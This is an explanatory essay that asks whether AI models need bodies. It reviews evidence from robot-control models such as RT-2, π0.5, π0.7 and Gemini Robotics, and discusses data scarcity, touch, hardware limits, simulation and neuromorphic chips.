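If a body teaches a mind something that nothing else can, a model that learns to control a robot should also improve at other tasks, such as reasoning about space or causes. If general intelligence can develop without a body, a model trained on text and pictures should be able to use what it has learned to control a robot. Both could be true. So far, there is good evidence that training on text and pictures helps models control robots, but very little evidence that training on robots improves models at other tasks.

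### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from web data to answer questions about images. They then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, many of them made while a person steered the robot remotely.

One example is π0.5, from the California company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells a robot to clean a bedroom, the model works roughly as follows, according to Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*:

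1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists take pictures, and sensors report the positions of its joints.
2. The network converts the pictures, the joint positions and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers that it can process together.
3. It writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow".
4. A smaller part of the network, called the action expert, turns that step and the latest pictures into movements. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them ten times, until they form a plausible series of 50 commands for the arms, grippers and wheels.
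5. Simple controllers move the motors towards each target in turn, at 50 commands a second, so the series covers one second.
6. The robot takes new pictures, and the process starts again. The model rewrites the description of the step less often than it plans new movements.

Steps 2 and 3 depend heavily on what the model learned from the web, such as what a pillow looks like and that pillows belong on beds. The model has to learn the movements in step 4 mainly from robot data, because web pages don't contain joint commands.

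### RT-2 and what the web can teach a robot

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was one of the first models of this kind, and it output movements as text. The engineers divided the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the hand goes to the left, into 256 equal intervals, and the model output the number of an interval as it would a word. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (*RT-2*, 2023) trained it on web data and on demonstrations that 13 robots had performed over 17 months in an office kitchen.

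RT-2 is a robot control model built on a vision-language model. RT-1, an earlier model, used the same robot data but wasn't built on a vision-language model. Both succeeded in over 90% of familiar tasks. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. The difference was larger for instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The best version of RT-2 carried out 60% of these, compared with 17% for RT-1.

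RT-2 was also much larger than RT-1, so the researchers trained several versions to find out how much the web data contributed.

| Training | Success in unfamiliar conditions, 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 9% | Not tested |
| Web data, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web data, then both together | 44% | 63% |

A robot without web training can probably do better than 9%. The network that scored 9% had five billion weights, far too many for the amount of robot data, and RT-1, which is about 140 times smaller, reached 32% with the same data. Even compared with 32%, web training helped a lot.

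However, RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. It learned which object to move and where to put it, but its physical skills were limited to those in the robot demonstrations. The model could identify a rock as a good hammer, but it couldn't fold a towel or reliably pick things up by the handle. In one test it reached the right pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table.

### Cleaning unfamiliar homes

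Black and colleagues tested whether such a model could work in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, the web and written descriptions of the steps in a task.

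The robots then worked in three real homes that were not in the training data. In each home they put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and other items in a drawer, usually taking two to five minutes. They consistently made progress on these tasks, though they made mistakes. In mock homes, the model did about as well as a version that had trained in those rooms.

The researchers also removed one kind of data at a time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports the results of a test in which robots had to put named objects in the right place.

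| Data removed | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web data | 82% | 74% |
| Other robots in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
| Other robots in homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, so the scores must depend partly on which objects the testers chose. Still, removing web data clearly lowered scores only with new kinds of object, while removing data from other robots lowered them with both. Web data made no significant difference to performance on whole tasks such as clearing dishes.

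The web contributes more than this experiment measured, because even the version without web data started from a model already trained on the web. The experiment does show that web data is a poor substitute for physical experience on physical tasks. But most of that experience came from robots with different bodies, including arms that could not move around a room, so a robot can learn a lot from bodies other than its own.

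### Skills that move between bodies

A newer model, π0.7, provides stronger evidence of this. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The model had learned to fold laundry on smaller, lighter robots and had no recordings of the large arms doing so. It succeeded 80% of the time. It grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms, whereas the people operating the small robots had often tilted the gripper.

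For comparison, ten expert operators tried to fold shirts by controlling the same arms remotely, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had practiced for an average of 375 hours with various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. So the model controlled an unfamiliar robot about as well as an expert did on a first attempt, which is a much lower standard than how well a person folds a shirt by hand.

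Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that it is hard to say what counts as new, because the training data contain so many scenes and movements that they may include a related skill.

They also tried the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, giving it three to six instructions in a row. It followed a much higher share of them than earlier models had. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. After the researchers trained a planner on those spoken steps, the robot could do the task about as well without the person. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, an early air-fryer test succeeded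 5% of the time, then 95% after half an hour spent improving the explanation.

Web training helps π0.7 in another way. A separate model, trained on pictures and videos from the web, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and π0.7 moves the robot to make the scene match. In training, the robots had often moved food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the other way. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical to success. The picture model, which has no body, helped the robots go against a pattern in their physical training data.

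### Whether robot training improves other abilities

Researchers could test whether having a body makes a model more intelligent in general by training two copies of it. One would learn from a robot's camera images and the commands that moved the robot, and the other from the images alone. If the first copy then reasoned better about how objects fit together, it would have learned something general from controlling a body.

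No well-controlled study seems to have found that robot training improves a model's general abilities. The available results mostly concern the damage robot training can do to what a model has already learned. Brohan and colleagues kept web data in the mix while training RT-2 on robot data so that it wouldn't lose concepts it had learned earlier. Ai and colleagues let the action expert, the part of the network that produces robot movements, use information from the rest of the network, but blocked its errors from changing the other weights.

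The clearest measurement comes from PaLM-E, a 2023 Google model that Danny Driess and colleagues trained on text, images and robot tasks. The smallest version lost 87% of its original score on tests of writing text, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, lost about 4%. The training also included many images, so the robot tasks may not account for the whole loss. A large model could evidently learn robot tasks while keeping most of its language ability, but there was no sign that the robot tasks improved that ability.

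Google DeepMind also makes models that reason about physical scenes and plan a robot's work, while another model controls the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the latest as a large step forward in understanding video. An improvement of this kind doesn't show whether the model needed a body, because engineers can also teach a model about space with labelled pictures, as the SenseNova-SI results on questions about rooms showed.

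The lack of evidence that controlling robots improves reasoning matters because this would be the most direct support for the claim that minds learn from having bodies. If controlling robots greatly improved reasoning, laboratories that want better reasoning would have a strong reason to use robot data. Yet the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are not known to have gained any of their ability from robots.

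Supporters of embodiment can reasonably reply that robot data are still scarce, so any benefit might appear only with much more data. They can also point out that a model trained to copy recordings has not chosen its own actions and discovered their results, as a child does. It learns more like Held and Hein's kitten in the basket, except that it also receives the motor commands. Some newer training uses robots' own attempts, including failures, but few researchers have checked whether this improves anything besides robot control. The claim that systems learn something general from having a body therefore remains largely untested, and the existing evidence gives it little support.

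### How skilled robots are at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its newest vision-language-action model, on 10 November 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports some of the results. In a trial on car production lines in Germany and Hungary, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

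| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Sort car parts | Not reported | 96% |

This is fast progress, but most adults would do all four tasks almost every time. Even a 96% success rate may be too low for a factory, because a robot that handled one part every ten seconds would make about 14 mistakes an hour. Google DeepMind has not published how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving.

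Hands with several fingers are harder to control than simple grippers. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model before Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but in only 40% of attempts at a ziplock bag task with a human-like hand. The tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the hands alone. DeepMind said at the time that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* now advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a robot that fails at sweeping almost half the time.

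Independent tests would be better evidence, but few exist, and they tend to cover older models. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by researchers at Stanford, teams competed on 50 long household tasks in a simulator. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. On MolmoSpaces, another public benchmark, π0.5 scored 20.5% and a compressed version of it scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. These results are far below the success rates in Physical Intelligence's own tests. The tasks differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat a company's best figures as typical.

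Robots at work also still get human help. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published a statement from a customer whose robots pack orders. The customer praised each new model for improving speed and success, and said this meant less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". A robot that needs help once an hour can still be useful, because one person can look after many robots, but it would not reliably pass Wozniak's coffee test in any given kitchen.

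The range of tasks is growing quickly, though. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence had to train its model further to solve a set of difficult challenges it called the Robot Olympics. By April, π0.7 could do several of them, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, about as well as models specially trained for each.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox.

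Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, like Brooks's argument for starting with insects. Evolution has made movement and perception so efficient that people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning seems harder than it is because people do it badly.

The evolutionary account explains why movement is hard, but not what today's robots lack. Researchers usually point to data, touch or machinery, and each explanation has different implications for whether minds need bodies.

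### Too little data

The roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need around 90,000 years to read them all. A dataset of 10,000 hours of robot recordings, which was large at the time, would take just over a year to play without stopping.

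Companies have since tried to close the gap with recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video from wearable cameras. That is about 114 years of video, still roughly 1/800 as long as the reading.

But the size of the gap depends on how we measure it. At LeCun's estimate of two megabytes a second for human vision, a million hours of video would contain 7,200 terabytes, about 80 to 120 times as much as a language model's text. A more serious problem is that video doesn't record how hard someone squeezed a sponge. Goldberg recommends using traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work.

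A lack of data would explain why robots lag behind in physical skill, without implying that general intelligence needs a body. People have been writing things down for thousands of years, so there is a huge amount of text, but nobody had a reason to record the commands for moving an arm. If they had, robots might now be better at physical tasks than at mathematics. The lack of data does support the narrower claim that machines can't in practice get good at physical work without data from bodies of some kind.

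### Missing touch

In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity because companies train them mainly on video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In one experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although they could still see it and move their fingers. Brooks points out that speech and image recognition benefited from decades of work on how to record sounds and pictures, but there is no comparable tradition for touch.

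This account comes closest to supporting the view that minds need bodies, because it is based on information that a body provides and that text and video largely leave out. The information is about contact, such as slipping, pressure and texture. It would help a robot thread a needle, but there is no obvious reason it would help a model plan a project. People can also write down some of what they learn by touch, such as the fact that wet glass is slippery.

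Recent results suggest that robots can do more without touch than Brooks expected. RT-2 couldn't fold a towel, but π0.7 folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables using cameras and joint positions. However, these robots use simple grippers, and robots still often fail at the hardest finger work, so these successes don't refute Brooks.

### Weak hands and slow motors

A robot may also fail because its hardware can't carry out the action its software has correctly chosen. A human hand is strong, soft, sensitive and able to heal, and no robot hand yet combines all of these. DeepMind acknowledged in July 2026 that its robots also need to move faster.

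Remote control helps show whether a robot fails because of its machinery or its control software. If an expert can do a task easily by steering the robot, its motors and grippers must be good enough, so the fault lies with the model. If the expert also fails, better software may not help much. On the shirt-folding task, π0.7 succeeded as often as the experts steering the robot. Anyone who could fold the shirt by hand would do better than both, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the arms, the lack of touch or the awkwardness of remote control. This is only one task, and the experts would no doubt have improved with practice.

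The limits of robots' motors and materials do not support the claim that minds need bodies. A person wearing thick mittens is clumsier but no less intelligent. If these limits fully explained Moravec's paradox, robots would already have the right kind of mind and would need only better hands.

### Learning in a simulator

Robots can also get physical experience in simulators. A simulated robot tries random movements, receives points for useful results and gradually repeats what works. Thousands of copies can practise at once. But a simulator never matches reality exactly, so a robot may learn tricks that work only in simulation. To reduce this problem, engineers often vary the friction, weights and delays between attempts. A controller that copes with all these variations is more likely to work in the real world, which is like one more variation.

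Training in simulation works well for walking and flying. In 2020 researchers in Zurich trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation, and the robot then walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation that the simulator did not include. In 2023 a drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had learned to race in a simulator that its makers had corrected with data from real flights.

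Handling objects is harder, because small errors in friction or shape can determine whether something slips. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate program worked out the necessary turns, and in 2019 the real hand completed them 60% of the time for moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the time for the most difficult ones. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises five earlier reviews of robots and language models and lists weak transfer from simulation as a limitation in two of them.

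These successes show that a machine can learn some physical skills before it has a physical body. That fits the view that a simulated body is enough, and counts against the view that learning must take place in the real world. But simulators work better for some tasks than for others, as the weaker results for hands show. A simulator that is good enough for learning to walk may be useless for learning to tie shoelaces.

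### The computers that robots carry

The models in these experiments run on conventional digital hardware, often in another building. The largest version of RT-2 was too big for any computer a robot could carry, so it ran on chips in a data centre and sent commands only one to three times a second. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence also offered customers its latest models over a network (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*).

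A network connection adds a delay, but π0.7 plans many movements at a time, so the robot can continue with the old plan while it waits for a new one. The model's training includes delays of up to 240 milliseconds, slightly longer than a typical human reaction time.

Smaller models can run on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a version that runs this way and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. The compressed version of π0.5 fits on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small GPU board whose eight gigabytes of memory were too little for the original. The board draws at most about 25 watts, not much more than a human brain, but the model can do far less than a brain can.

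Neuromorphic parts could reduce power and delays further. For example, an event camera copies a feature of the eye. Each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness changes, which saves time by skipping parts of the scene that stay the same. In 2020 researchers in Zurich used these cameras on a drone that dodged thrown balls with a reaction time of 3.5 milliseconds. The drone processed the signals on an ordinary computer, so the gain came from the sensor rather than a brain-like chip.

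In 2024 a team at Delft University of Technology flew a drone with an event camera and Intel's Loihi chip. A neural network on the chip estimated the drone's motion from the camera's signals and turned this into flight commands. Running the network took 7 to 12 milliwatts, on top of the nearly one watt the chip used when idle. On a small GPU, the same network took about two watts, on top of one watt when idle, and ran at least ten times slower.

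This saves two watts on a real robot, but the rest of the machine uses far more. A drone that weighs about a kilogram needs roughly a hundred watts or more just to stay in the air. The same saving would matter much more to a robot the size of an insect. The flying task was also very simple compared with cleaning a kitchen.

Fellous and colleagues hope for larger benefits from copying how the nervous system divides its work. The spinal cord reacts within milliseconds while the cortex plans much further ahead, and they suggest that robots organized similarly would be more flexible and robust. Robots such as those running π0.5 already have a simple version of this division, with written steps at the top, one-second plans below them and fast motor controllers at the bottom. Engineers built these layers with ordinary chips, so a robot can divide its work this way without brain-like hardware.
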